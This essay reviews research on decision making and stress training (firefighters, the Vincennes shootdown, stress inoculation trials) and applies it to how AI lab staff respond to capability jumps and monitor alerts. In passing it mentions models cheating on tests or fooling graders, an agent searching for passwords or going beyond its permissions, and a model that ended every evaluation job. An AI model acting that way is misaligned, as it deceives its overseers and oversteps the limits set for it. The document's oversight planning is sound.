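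In the third variant, the commander understands the situation but is unsure whether the usual response will work, so they imagine carrying it out. One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign. He imagined putting her in the standard harness, realised that moving her into position would endanger her and his crew, and rejected the idea. He also rejected the standard alternative, tried to think of a different way of using it, and then settled on a ladder belt, all in less than a minute. But firefighters wear these belts over thick coats, and the woman slipped out of the belt. Luckily, she fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. A rope around her wrists would have been simpler, but he never thought of it.

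A commander who works like this always has an action ready, which is vital when a fire is growing. But they stop at the first option that seems good enough, so they may never think of a better one. Keinan's threatened students also stopped looking too early, though a fire commander has a much better reason for stopping early.

Interviews are a weak way to find out how people think. The officers were describing events from memory, some from more than five years earlier, and people often can't report accurately why they did something. Klein and colleagues had to infer much of what the officers could not report. When an officer could not name an alternative, the interviewers sometimes suggested one so they could count a decision point. They had no formal check on whether two coders would classify a decision the same way, and they did not assess whether the decisions were correct. They offered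 the model as a hypothesis and said the interviews were not firm evidence for it. In the model's favor, they had expected to find officers comparing options, and they had deliberately asked for difficult incidents, which should have made such comparisons more common.

The most useful incident for a lab is the one the officers were least prepared for. In midwinter, a tank ruptured and caught fire at an oil pumping station, and the local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it. Elsewhere, officers had decided by recognition at 87% of decision points, but here they did so at only 10 of 22. They compared options at eight and invented a response at the other four. (The study's text gives a higher share for deliberation than its table does.) The chiefs achieved little for two days and stopped on the third to plan. "Our heads were like stone," one said. The fire took a week to contain, and the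 chiefs succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw immediately what to do.

### Straight from assessment to action

Helmet camera footage shows what commanders did without relying on their memories. Sabrina Cohen-Hatton, a British fire officer and psychologist, worked with Philip Butler and Robert Honey to study footage from commanders at 33 real incidents in the UK. They coded each commander's activity as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. Under official guidance, commanders should form a plan after assessing the situation and before acting. But they were significantly more likely to go straight from assessment to action, even at the start of an incident, when planning might seem most useful.

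A camera can't record a plan that someone makes silently. But a silent plan is no help to the crew, and Cohen-Hatton and Honey, in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes* (2015), tested a way of getting commanders to plan openly. They taught them three "decision controls", questions to ask once an action has come to mind:

- Why am I doing this?
- What do I expect to happen?
- Are the benefits worth the risks?

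Cohen-Hatton and Honey randomly assigned experienced commanders to about an hour of training on the questions or to a standard course of the same length. Both groups practised on film of a water rescue, then took charge of simulated incidents, such as a house fire with a child trapped inside. In each of three experiments, those who had learned the questions were much less likely to go straight from assessment to action.

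| Setting | Commanders | Reduction in going straight to action (d) | Seconds to respond to a surprise: decision controls | Seconds to respond to a surprise: standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 46 | 1.62 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Training ground, no fire | 10 | 2.82 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Burning building | 24 | 1.87 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

These effects are very large by the usual standards, partly because the experimenters measured almost exactly what they had taught. In the virtual and burning buildings, the trained commanders also more often anticipated what might happen next, such as a fire spreading next door. The difference was clearest in the burning building, where they did this about five times each on average, compared with once in the other group.

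The questions did not obviously slow anyone down, since none of the differences in response time was statistically significant. But the trained group took over a second longer in the burning building, and an experiment with only 24 people can't rule out a delay of about two seconds. That could matter at a fire, but hardly at a lab, where even the fastest decisions take minutes.

It is less clear whether the training helped, since Cohen-Hatton and Honey had no evidence that it improved decisions or communication. They coded the footage themselves, and in the first experiment they tested people within an hour of training, so it can't show how long the habit lasts. Trained commanders also took up the question about benefits and risks least, though it is probably the most important one for someone deciding whether to pause a model. They mentioned it significantly more than the comparison group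 only in the burning building.

Klein and colleagues doubted that commanders who must act quickly should learn to generate and compare several options. Decision controls are compatible with that view, since a commander needs only one option to ask the questions. But the questions won't produce an option that hasn't come to mind, such as the rope. For a lab, the second question is perhaps the most valuable, because an expectation can turn out to be wrong. In one of Klein's incidents, a commander expected the smoke from a factory to turn white within a minute if his hoses were reaching the source of the fire. When it didn't, he realised the source was somewhere else.

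### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The plane had left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes's crew thought it was an F-14 fighter about to attack them. Seven minutes after takeoff the ship's captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles at it, and all 290 people on board died.

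Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). A few minutes after the Airbus took off, an operator picked up an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship received it only briefly, and it may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment set to the range of the airfield. The Airbus was sending a civilian signal throughout. One officer suggested the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

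As the aircraft came closer, a petty officer reported, eventually by shouting, that it was descending towards the ship. It was climbing, and his own console should have shown this. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the same information in front of him, but he passed on the report without checking it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said later of the people who had reported the descent. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not display altitude in real time.

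General George Crist, who reviewed the findings as head of US Central Command, thought "scenario fulfillment" was the most reasonable explanation. Once the petty officer was sure that an F-14 was attacking, his mind may have rejected information that did not fit and misread it as information that did. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior officer, doubted that it was. He argued that the crew would have treated the unidentified aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label, because it had come from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship during a battle and was not answering warnings. Both men defended Rogers, who had held his fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. He then had less than a minute to make the final decision.

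David Carlson, who commanded another American ship nearby, USS Sides, was less forgiving. He wrote in the naval magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that the shooting was the climax of a pattern of aggressiveness on Rogers's part. His own crew had decided that the aircraft was not hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Some later analysts have suggested that the Vincennes crew was looking up an old tracking number, which the system had since given to a different aircraft that really was descending, so someone may have read a correct figure for the wrong plane.

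These explanations call for different remedies, since stress training would not fix a confusing numbering system and a better display would not restrain an aggressive captain. Crist also found that Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to another post and replaced him with an inexperienced one, which removed a check on the reports. Expectation probably played a part, since several people accepted a false reading that fitted what they already believed, but the case does not show that it was the main cause. The US Navy responded by setting up a research programme on decision making under stress, which led to much of the later work on training.

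The error also continued after the event. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public account with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had described the plane as diving and outside its normal air corridor, when it was climbing and inside the corridor. A lab that has to tell a government about a model within hours could easily pass on its own first misreading in the same way.

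The officer advising Rogers could have corrected the most serious mistake by glancing at his console. Similarly, someone at a lab should open the original transcript or log before leaders use a summary of it to make a decision the lab can't undo. Lab leaders have a great advantage over Rogers, who thought he might lose his ship if he waited and knew he could not call back a missile. They can usually pause a model or cut its internet access, and reverse the decision the next day if it was a mistake.

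### When to trust an expert's intuition

Klein admired experts' intuition. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won a Nobel prize in economics, had spent much of his career documenting how it fails. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and discovered that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that people can develop trustworthy intuition only if two conditions hold:

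1. Their environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues to what is happening or what will happen next.
2. They have had a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Firefighters and nurses in neonatal intensive care often meet both conditions. Some of these nurses can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, even if they can't say how they know. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker players can't know the next card, but with practice they learn which bets are good.

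In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and since he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. People feel sure when the information they have is consistent, even if it is flimsy or repetitive. Someone may also be skilled at one part of a job but not another, and they and their colleagues may not know where the skill ends. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule among professionals.

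They did not discuss AI labs, so applying their conditions to a capability jump is a matter of argument. I would expect roughly this division, which a lab could check by recording its staff's quick judgements and seeing how they turn out:

| Judgement | Are there reliable cues? | Does practice bring quick, clear feedback? | How far to trust a quick answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hardware or network fault has stopped a run | Mostly | Yes, often the same day | A long way, from people who fix such faults |
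| A high score comes from a familiar flaw in the test | Often | Yes, once someone reads the transcripts | As a first guess to check |
| An agent has gone beyond what it may do | Partly, because logs record actions but not reasons | Some, from past alerts | Enough to stop it, but not to explain it |
| A new ability makes the model dangerous outside the lab | Very few | Rarely, and late | Hardly at all |

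An engineer who has traced hundreds of crashed runs has learned from experience much as a firefighter does. Evaluation staff learn in a similar way from test flaws, such as the bug at Anthropic that cut models off from most of the text they needed. But the cues they learn go out of date faster than a firefighter's, because fire behaves much as it did twenty years ago, while a new model may cheat on a test in a way that no earlier model did.

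Judging what a new ability implies resembles forecasting politics, because each lab has only a handful of past cases and attackers, governments and competitors all affect the outcome. Feedback can also mislead. If a lab restricts a model and nothing bad happens, the restriction may have worked or may have been unnecessary. If it releases a model and nothing bad happens for six months, its leaders may conclude that they are good judges of risk when they were only lucky. Leaders can practice some of these decisions in simulators, but the quality of the feedback depends on how well the designers guessed what would really happen.

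Fractionated expertise is a particular danger here, because the same people often make both kinds of judgement. If 95 of every 100 startling scores at a lab come from a flaw in the test, a researcher who always blames the test will be right 95% of the time and get a reputation for good instincts, but will miss every real capability jump.

### Rival explanations

Experts can still help in a new situation by recognising that it is abnormal, an ability Kahneman and Klein regard as one of the marks of real expertise. The officer who left the burning house knew that something was wrong without knowing what it was. At a lab, an experienced researcher's remark that a transcript looks odd is a good reason to investigate, even if their explanation is unreliable.

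The next step is to write down several possible explanations for the evidence and work out what each one predicts that the others don't. A surprisingly high hacking score might mean that the model is much more capable, that the answers were in its training data, that it has found a way to fool the grader, or that someone has improved the software around it. If the software is responsible, the previous model should also improve when it gets the same software. If the model has fooled the grader, its supposed attacks should fail when a person tries them.

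Some tests that feel reassuring can't tell the explanations apart. Say staff think there is a 10% chance that the score reflects real ability and a 90% chance that the answers leaked. Running the same test again is nearly useless, because both explanations predict another high score. New problems are far more informative. If a truly capable model would pass them 80% of the time, and one that had memorised the old answers only 10% of the time, then after a pass the probability of real ability is

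(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47

After a failure it is about 2%. Nobody will know the true figures on the night, but even rough estimates help a team pick the test most likely to change its mind. OpenAI's staff followed the same logic when they retested Astra on a replacement for ExploitBench.

The group should also write down the possible explanations before it settles on one. On the Vincennes, someone suggested once that the aircraft was an airliner, and the idea did not come up again. Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already ended in disaster and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. The facilitator then collects reasons from each person, starting with the leader, which makes it easier for junior people to voice doubts. Kahneman and Klein do not cite a trial showing that premortems improve decisions, but a lab's leaders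 could run one in only a few minutes before approving a release.

None of this works when a decision has to be made in minutes. A duty officer who sees an agent searching for passwords should stop it first and leave explaining its behaviour to people who have a day to do it. Like the chiefs at the pumping station, those people can also call in outsiders, such as government testers or researchers who have studied similar behaviour in other models. But the consultants those chiefs called had fought similar fires before, and after a large enough capability jump there may be nobody who has seen anything like the new behaviour.

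## Stress inoculation training: method and measured effect

Stress inoculation training teaches people how stress works and how to cope with it, then has them practise under rising pressure. In trials, it has usually made people calmer and, to a lesser degree, better at the task. Nearly all of those trials tested students, athletes, police officers, medical staff or novice pilots, mostly on tasks that took minutes, so they are much stronger evidence for training a lab's duty officers than for training its chief executive.

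### From phobias to warships

Donald Meichenbaum, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, developed stress inoculation training in the early 1970s to treat phobias, and therapists later used it for pain and anger. It is named after vaccination because someone who has coped with mild stress should cope better with severe stress. A skilled therapist worked intensively with each patient, mainly to relieve anxiety, anger or depression.

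In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to defend it against an Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. The next year the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Johnston and Paris, who worked at a Navy training laboratory in Orlando, trace the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS) to these two incidents. Its researchers, funded by the Office of Naval Research, looked for ways to train individuals and teams to make fewer errors in battle. One method they tested was stress exposure training, a form of stress inoculation training for work tasks.

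In *Stress Exposure Training*, Driskell and Johnston kept Meichenbaum's three phases but removed the therapist, and aimed to improve performance as well as reduce anxiety. They argued that ordinary training falls short because people learn in quiet, predictable conditions and then have to work in noisy, confusing ones. In one experiment they cite, practice in calm conditions improved people's decisions in those conditions but not under time pressure.

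### What trainees do in the three phases

Trainers begin by explaining why the course is worth the time, often with accounts of real accidents. They then describe how trainees will feel under stress, what is likely to happen around them, and what they can do about it. Someone who has never noticed their heart pounding at work may think something is badly wrong and worry about that instead of the task. Expecting it makes it less distracting. Driskell and Johnston describe an experiment in which people who got this information before a stressful decision task on a computer felt less anxious, were more confident and made fewer errors than people who got only general instructions.

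In the second phase, trainees learn coping skills. The simplest is slow breathing. In box breathing, a common pattern, they breathe in, hold, breathe out and hold again, each for a count of about four. Trainees also learn to manage distracting thoughts with self-talk. People under stress divide their attention between the task and worries about themselves, so trainees learn to notice a thought such as "they'll blame me for this" and replace it with one about the task, such as "which jobs are still running?" Trainers also teach trainees to control their attention. They explain when and why people get distracted, then have trainees work amid noise and practise returning to the task after each interruption.

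Trainees also practise skills specific to their job. If the job has fixed steps, they may overlearn them, which means practising beyond the point where they can do them correctly. In one experiment, people overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun, and eight weeks later they made 65% fewer errors than a comparison group. But Driskell and Johnston warn that overlearning can lead people to repeat a response after it has stopped being right. A lab's duty officers might usefully overlearn how to cut a model's internet access, but they shouldn't learn a standard answer to whether restoring access is safe.

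Decision skills have to suit the time available. In an experiment by Johnston, Driskell and Salas, people who had learned to quickly consider a few options did better on a realistic task than people who had learned to search and compare systematically. Driskell and Johnston think quick methods suit situations with little time and ambiguous data. An on-call lead deciding whether to stop an agent faces those conditions, but a group with a whole day to compare options does not.

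The third phase is practice under stress. Trainers usually wait until trainees can do the task, because intense pressure early on makes it harder to learn. They then add stressors from the job, such as time limits, noise or extra tasks, and gradually raise the pressure. Keinan found that stress training worked only when trainees had some success during it. An exercise that overwhelms people may teach them that they can't cope. For this reason, Driskell and Johnston don't recommend making exercises as frightening as the real event, even where that is possible.

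### Large effects on anxiety, smaller ones on performance

Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996), in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants and 70 comparisons between trained and untrained groups. The last column gives the correlations converted to d, assuming groups of equal size.

| Outcome | Comparisons | Effect (r) | Roughly equivalent d |
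|---|---|---|---|
| Performance anxiety (fear of a particular task, such as an exam or a speech) | 19 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| State anxiety (how anxious someone feels at the time) | 40 | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| Performance under stress | 11 | 0.30 | 0.6 |

A d of 0.6 means the average trained person did better than about 73% of untrained people. An effect that large would be well worth having, but the estimate comes from only 11 comparisons, only one of them outside a laboratory. The effect on performance was smaller (r = 0.24) among people who were not unusually anxious to begin with.

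The training had its strongest effect on fear of the specific task people had trained for, which Saunders and colleagues thought reasonable. It affects performance less directly, since a calm person still needs the knowledge and skill to do the job. Most of the courses also focused on relieving anxiety. People who had more sessions became less anxious but did not perform better, so Saunders and colleagues suggested that reducing anxiety may be necessary but not sufficient for better performance.

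Expectations may also explain part of the gap. Researchers usually measure anxiety by asking people how they feel, and someone who has just taken a course on staying calm may feel obliged to report that it worked. The effect on performance anxiety was 0.59 when the comparison group got nothing, but 0.38 when it spent the same amount of time on another activity, so some of the relief seems to come from getting any kind of attention. The effect on performance was about the same with both kinds of comparison group, though only two comparisons used a group that did another activity.

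How people practised made a considerable difference. Some courses had trainees imagine the stressful situation and others had them act it out.

| Type of practice | Effect on performance anxiety (r) | Effect on performance (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining the situation | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Acting it out | 0.27 | 0.48 |

If this pattern holds, a lab that wants better decisions should have its staff carry out the response, even if they would feel better after a guided visualisation.

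Smaller groups also did better on performance. Saunders and colleagues fitted the line

z = 0.689 − 0.046 × (number of trainees)

where z is a transformed version of r. For a group of four it predicts an r of about 0.47, and for a group of twelve about 0.14. A line through 11 points is too rough for planning class sizes exactly, but it is a reason not to train a whole department in one lecture.

More seriously, very few of the studies in the meta-analysis raised the pressure gradually, so Saunders and colleagues couldn't test whether doing so helps. Graded practice is the most distinctive part of the method, and the case for it depends on separate experiments and on the plausible idea that people learn badly when they are overwhelmed.

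### Practice under pressure alone

Some trainers, especially in sport, skip most of the teaching and have people practise while something is at stake, which is called pressure training. *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, by Low, Sandercock and colleagues, combined 14 studies with 394 participants, an average of 28 per study. Ten studies were about sport and four were about police shooting. Largely the same researchers ran three of the police studies. The trainers made people anxious by, for example, having coaches judge them, offering money, or making losers clean the changing room.

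Trained people did much better on later tests under pressure (g = 0.85). The average fell to 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.94, without one study of police SWAT team recruits that had an exceptionally large effect. (The abstract prints a wider interval, 0.43 to 1.12.) In one of the golf experiments, the trained group holed over two and a half more putts out of 25 than the comparison group. The comparison groups had practised just as much without the pressure, so extra practice can't explain the difference.

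Pressure training may teach people to do a task while anxious, and it doesn't seem to work by calming them down. Low and colleagues describe an experiment in which darts players who had practised while anxious were still anxious in the final test but kept up their accuracy. Players who had been put under pressure without throwing darts got worse. Learning to work while anxious would help a lab's staff, since nobody can guarantee that they will feel calm during a capability jump.

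A golfer gets instant feedback on a putt, unlike someone who decides to restrict a model. Low and colleagues found no experiment that tested whether practising one skill under pressure improved another.

### New stressors and new tasks

An AI lab can't rehearse the exact capability jump it will face, so it matters whether stress training helps with stressors and tasks that people did not train for. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, tested this in two laboratory experiments. In one, people did a task under either noise or time pressure, trained for that stressor, and did the task again, first under the same stressor and then under the other. In the other experiment, they switched to a new task instead of a new stressor. In both, people felt less stressed and performed better after the training, and they kept those benefits when the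 stressor or task changed.

This result is encouraging, but the two laboratory tasks probably resembled each other more than a training exercise resembles a real emergency. Driskell and Johnston also mention no untrained comparison group in their account of the experiments, and without one, familiarity with this sort of task could explain part of the improvement.

A study with real aircraft is more persuasive. In *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight* (McClernon, McCauley and colleagues, 2011), 30 people with no flying experience learned to make turns in a simulator. Half, chosen at random, then spent five minutes with a foot in very cold water while an experimenter told them to breathe normally, concentrate on the task and watch the values they had to maintain. They practised in the simulator for another ten minutes with the foot still in the water. The others practised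 for the same amount of time without the cold water.

After a short break, everyone flew a real light aircraft for 15 minutes with an instructor beside them. The group that had trained in cold water flew more smoothly, according to the aircraft's recordings, and got higher marks from instructors who did not know which group anyone was in. Cold water has little in common with a first flight, so what they learned must have been fairly general. Like the darts players, they performed better but felt no less stressed than the other group.

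McClernon and colleagues tested novices within minutes of training, so they can't say how long the benefit lasts. In the aircraft, the novices repeated a task they had just learned in the simulator, using an identical display. They did not have to work out what was happening, which is the hardest part of responding to a capability jump.

### Doctors, paramedics and police

Professionals have already worked under pressure, so training might help them less than it helps novices. Aronson, Henderson and colleagues tested 61 junior emergency doctors in Chicago (*Effects of Brief Mental Skills Training on Emergency Medicine Residents' Stress Response*, 2022). The 25 in the training group had a 20-minute interactive lecture on four skills: breathing, self-talk, picturing success, and using a cue word to focus. About a month later, they got a five-minute refresher and then treated a mannequin standing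 in for a critically ill patient while an examiner watched.

The training made no significant difference to participants' anxiety, heart rate or heart rate variability. Yet 91% of the trained group called the subject very relevant to junior doctors, compared with 26% of the untrained group. A lab that judges a course by its feedback forms could keep paying for an ineffective one.

The trial does not show that coping skills are useless to doctors. Aronson and colleagues calculated that they needed 36 people in each group but had only 25 in the training group. They assigned the first participants alternately by surname, then added volunteers to the comparison group on the day of the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. They did not track whether anyone practised in the intervening month, or compare how well the two groups treated the patient. The safest conclusion is that a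 single short lecture is probably too little.

Results for surgeons are more encouraging. Tjønnås, Guzmán-García and colleagues (2022), in *Stress in surgical educational environments*, reviewed 61 articles, 13 of which covered mental training such as coaching, mentally rehearsing operations and courses in coping skills. They concluded that this training had clear positive effects on surgeons' stress and performance. But the courses varied widely, and much of the research uses simulators in which surgeons practise instrument movements. The evidence therefore supports teaching coping skills to people who do delicate manual work, but only indirectly supports teaching them to people who make decisions in meetings.

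The medical trial closest to a duty officer's job took place in Finland. In *Effectiveness of Finnish SISU training in enhancing prehospital personnels' work performance*, Vihonen, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) randomly split 16 paramedics into two groups. One group spent two days learning about stress, controlled breathing, mental focus and common errors of judgement. Within ten days, all the paramedics went through three realistic simulated emergencies on consecutive days. Observers who did not know which paramedics had been trained scored each one's situational awareness and decisions out of 10.

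The groups showed no real difference in the first two emergencies, even though one involved a father with a gun. In the third, a jet-ski accident, the trained group had a median score of 10 and the untrained group 6. Vihonen and colleagues suggest that stress had built up over the three days and that training protected people from it. That is possible, and it would matter to a lab whose staff face repeated alerts. But the paramedics worked in teams of four, so the experiment compared two trained teams with two untrained ones, and one good or bad team could have produced the result.

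In the third emergency, the trained paramedics had higher heart rates than the untrained group, but better measures of recovery afterwards. Both groups rated their own awareness and decisions highly throughout, including the untrained group on the day it scored 6, so their managers could not have used self-assessment to identify who needed help.

The course came from a Finnish police programme. In an earlier randomised trial, trained officers from a special unit showed better awareness and made more correct decisions in realistic incidents. Harri Gustafsberg, who is affiliated with the programme, co-wrote both studies. Few experiments have measured decisions, so it would be worth having outsiders repeat them with more teams.

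In the newest and most intensive police trial, *A novel integrated training program for police pistol use*, Liang, Ji and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 80 Chinese police cadets to slow breathing, mindfulness, both, or neither. Mindfulness here meant noticing thoughts and bodily sensations without judging them. The cadets had 40-minute sessions five times a week for four weeks. The breathing group took about six breaths a minute, with the out-breath slightly longer than the in-breath. Afterwards, all three trained groups shot better at fixed targets, under time pressure, and in a 35-second exercise with cover and several targets. Cadets who had learned both skills improved the most.

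The effects were very large, with group membership accounting for more than half of the relevant variation in scores on every task. Effects of that size usually shrink when other researchers repeat an experiment. The cadets also knew whether they had trained, and those who had may have tried harder. Every cadet had to shoot at every target, so the trial measured aim and speed but did not test whether breathing exercises help an officer decide not to fire.

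### Telling people that stress helps

Stress reappraisal takes much less time than a full course. People learn that their racing heart can help them, for instance by sending more oxygen to the brain, rather than learning to calm down. *Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress-is-enhancing mindset interventions* (Bosshard and Gomez, 2024) pooled 44 results from randomised trials and found a small improvement in performance (d = 0.23), which would put the average participant ahead of about 59% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when trainers combined reappraisal with other content (0.45), although that figure comes from only five results. It also tended to be larger for public performances (0.34) than for written tasks (0.20).

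In theory, people perform better when they see a demand as a challenge they can meet than when they see it as a threat. In *The effects of challenge and threat states on performance outcomes*, Hase, Nietschke and colleagues combined 62 recent studies with 7,418 participants and found that people in a challenge state performed only slightly better. One of the stronger studies they discuss, a preregistered two-week mindset course for esports players, found no relationship between these states and performance. A lab could include a few minutes of reappraisal in the first phase of its training because it takes so little time, but the benefit is likely to be small.

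Telling leaders that they are equal to a challenge is also risky, because their sense of threat after a capability jump may be accurate. Trainers should apply reappraisal to bodily sensations ("my heart is racing because I'm getting ready") and let leaders judge the model's danger from the evidence.

### Small trials, early tests and missing executives

Small trials give unreliable answers, and if only the successful ones are published, the average effect looks too large. The meta-analysis by Saunders and colleagues may suffer less from this bias than most. More than half of its studies were journal articles, but 17 were dissertations, which people usually finish whatever the result. Saunders and colleagues calculated that it would take 117 undiscovered studies with no effect to make the result for performance statistically insignificant. However, they treated several results from the same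 study as independent, which makes findings look more certain than they are, and far fewer missing studies could shrink the effect without eliminating it.

Low and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias in studies of pressure training, but the usual test for it often misses bias when there are only 14 studies. Reviews of psychological skills training, the wider field, give more reason for doubt. *Effects of psychological skills training on self-control, perceived physical self-defense capacity*, a September 2026 trial in elite wrestlers, cites a meta-analysis in which the benefits became less consistent when researchers counted only the stronger studies. It also cites an assessment of published reviews, in which about 90% of the reviews had concluded that such training works and nearly all were of critically low quality.

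The people who developed stress exposure training also produced much of the evidence for it. James Driskell and Eduardo Salas worked on both the 1996 meta-analysis and the 2001 experiment on transfer. This overlap is common in a small field and doesn't make the findings wrong, but it makes independent work such as the flight experiment more valuable.

Researchers also tend to test people soon after training. Only one of the 14 pressure-training studies tested whether the benefit lasted for weeks or months. A duty officer may go a year without a serious alert, so a lab needs to know how quickly the skills fade as much as how large the effect is right after the course. Until somebody measures how quickly they fade, short refreshers every few months are a sensible guess.

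None of these trials tested senior executives making strategic decisions. Executives are hard to recruit, there are few of them in any one company, and researchers can't easily say which of their decisions were correct. The gap is therefore unlikely to close soon, and a lab that trains its leaders this way will be extrapolating from results for people who do quite different work.

### Training an on-call safety lead

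The on-call safety lead responds when a monitor raises an alert, often alone and within minutes. The job is much like those in the trials, because the first response is urgent and largely procedural, and it can be practised.

In the first phase, the lead might spend an hour reviewing a real incident, such as when an early version of Mythos Preview ended every evaluation job at the company. The trainer would tell the lead that their heart may race, that messages will arrive faster than they can read them, and that they will be tempted to act on the first explanation that comes to mind. The lead would also learn how to handle each problem.

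For the second phase, they need only a few skills. They could take three slow breaths while the log loads, ask themselves "what can it still reach?" whenever they start to worry about blame, and return to the log after each interruption. They should also overlearn the steps for stopping a job, so that they can follow them when they are frightened or have just woken up.

The third phase could raise the pressure in four steps:

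1. The lead stops a test agent on a copy of the real system, with no time limit, until they can do it without mistakes.
2. They handle a new alert within OpenAI's 30-minute limit.
3. A second alert arrives halfway through, and a manager keeps asking for updates.
4. The exercise comes without warning at an inconvenient hour, and a senior researcher insists that stopping the job will waste a week's work.

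The lead should move to the next step only after doing well at the current one. Some alerts should turn out to be harmless, or the lead will learn to stop every job. Trainers should record how long the lead took, and whether the lead stopped the right job and checked the log, since someone can be confident and have a steady pulse but still handle an alert badly.

### Training a chief executive

A chief executive seldom has to act within minutes. Their most stressful moments will probably be conversations, such as telling a board that a flagship model isn't safe to release, or explaining to a government official why it is already in use. Practicing these conversations goes beyond what the trials tested, but it takes only a few hours, and reappraisal has looked slightly more useful for public performance than elsewhere.

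In the first phase, the executive needs to learn more about how stress may affect a meeting than about hormones. A short briefing could cover how groups under threat consult fewer people and how a leader can be under strain without feeling it. Accounts of other leaders' mistakes would probably hold the executive's attention better than a lecture on breathing.

The coping skills can be equally brief. Before a difficult call, the executive could breathe slowly for a minute and write down the decision they have to make. If they catch themselves thinking "we'll lose our lead", they could ask "what evidence would change my mind?" They could then return to the written decision whenever the conversation turns to blame.

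Decision makers could start graded practice by explaining a decision to one friendly colleague who has the same evidence. In a later session, two sceptical board members could question them, with only 20 minutes before a call to a regulator. Later still, a researcher could interrupt with a test result that contradicts the recommendation. Few people want to look foolish in front of their staff, so the group should be small and the first sessions private.

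The main risk is that training makes an executive more confident without making their decisions better. Observers should therefore score whether the executive asks for a third option, hears from the most junior person who has read the transcripts, and says what would make them reverse the decision.

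## Simulation, mental rehearsal, debriefs and team training

Even when an on-call lead handles an alert perfectly, the lab can still make a bad decision if the people with authority to pause a model hear about it late or in a softened form. Ambulance crews, operating theatre teams and fighter squadrons have a similar problem. They practise together in simulated emergencies and then talk through what happened. This makes them better in later simulations and probably at work, but it is less certain that it saves patients' lives.

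### How a crisis simulation runs

*Randomized controlled trial of multidisciplinary team stress and performance in immersive simulation* (Ghazali, Ragot and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical session at a simulation laboratory in Poitiers, France. Each team had the same makeup as a normal French emergency crew, with an emergency physician, a trainee doctor, a nurse and an ambulance driver.

The session begins with a 15-minute briefing. The team then spends 25 to 30 minutes treating a computer-controlled mannequin of a baby in shock, a failure of the circulation that can quickly kill. They must give fluids through a needle in the bone while alarms sound and the baby gets worse. At an inconvenient moment, people playing the parents burst into the room. The baby deteriorates further if the team misses a step, but it never dies, because a simulated death might affect people's stress and performance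 and make the sessions hard to compare.

The debrief then takes 30 to 45 minutes, longer than the emergency. The instructor describes something they saw, explains why it worried them, and asks what the team member was thinking. For example, the instructor might point out that nobody gave fluids for four minutes. If the nurse thought the doctor was about to do it, the team needs to work on communication. If nobody realised the baby needed fluids, they need to review their medical knowledge.

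A lab could copy this format by giving a safety team a set of transcripts and a deadline. An executive could take the place of the worried parents and walk in to ask whether Thursday's launch is still on.

A clock or an audience can put people under pressure even without an emergency. For *Simulation-based skills training*, Tjønnås, Das and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 Norwegian surgical trainees about practising keyhole surgery on simulators. Many found the time limits stressful, and one said "as soon as we started timing ourselves, it suddenly went horribly". Others enjoyed racing the clock, at least at first. Some also worried about what other people would think of their performance.

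As with the Trier test, the stress people report may not match their physical response. In *Stress responses in surgical trainees during simulation-based training courses in laparoscopy* (Tjønnås, Muller and colleagues, 2024), trainees with more surgical experience reported less stress during practice (r = −0.42) but had higher cortisol (r = 0.46). Both figures are rough because the study had only 24 trainees.

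### What crisis resource management teaches

The non-technical part of this training is called crisis resource management. The anaesthetist David Gaba and colleagues at Stanford adapted it around 1990 from airline training, which airlines had introduced after crashes in which a junior crew member noticed the danger but the captain did not grasp it. Ghazali and colleagues list its subjects as task management, teamwork, situational awareness and decision making. In practice, instructors spend much of their time on a few habits.

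Leaders learn to step back from hands-on work, give each job to a named person and keep watching the whole situation. At a lab, an executive who starts reading log files themselves may not notice that nobody has called the security team.

They also learn to maintain a shared understanding of the situation by regularly saying aloud what they think is happening and what they plan to do next, and asking who disagrees. In a review like the one Anthropic did of Mythos Preview, this would give a person with an odd finding a chance to mention it before someone wrote the recommendation.

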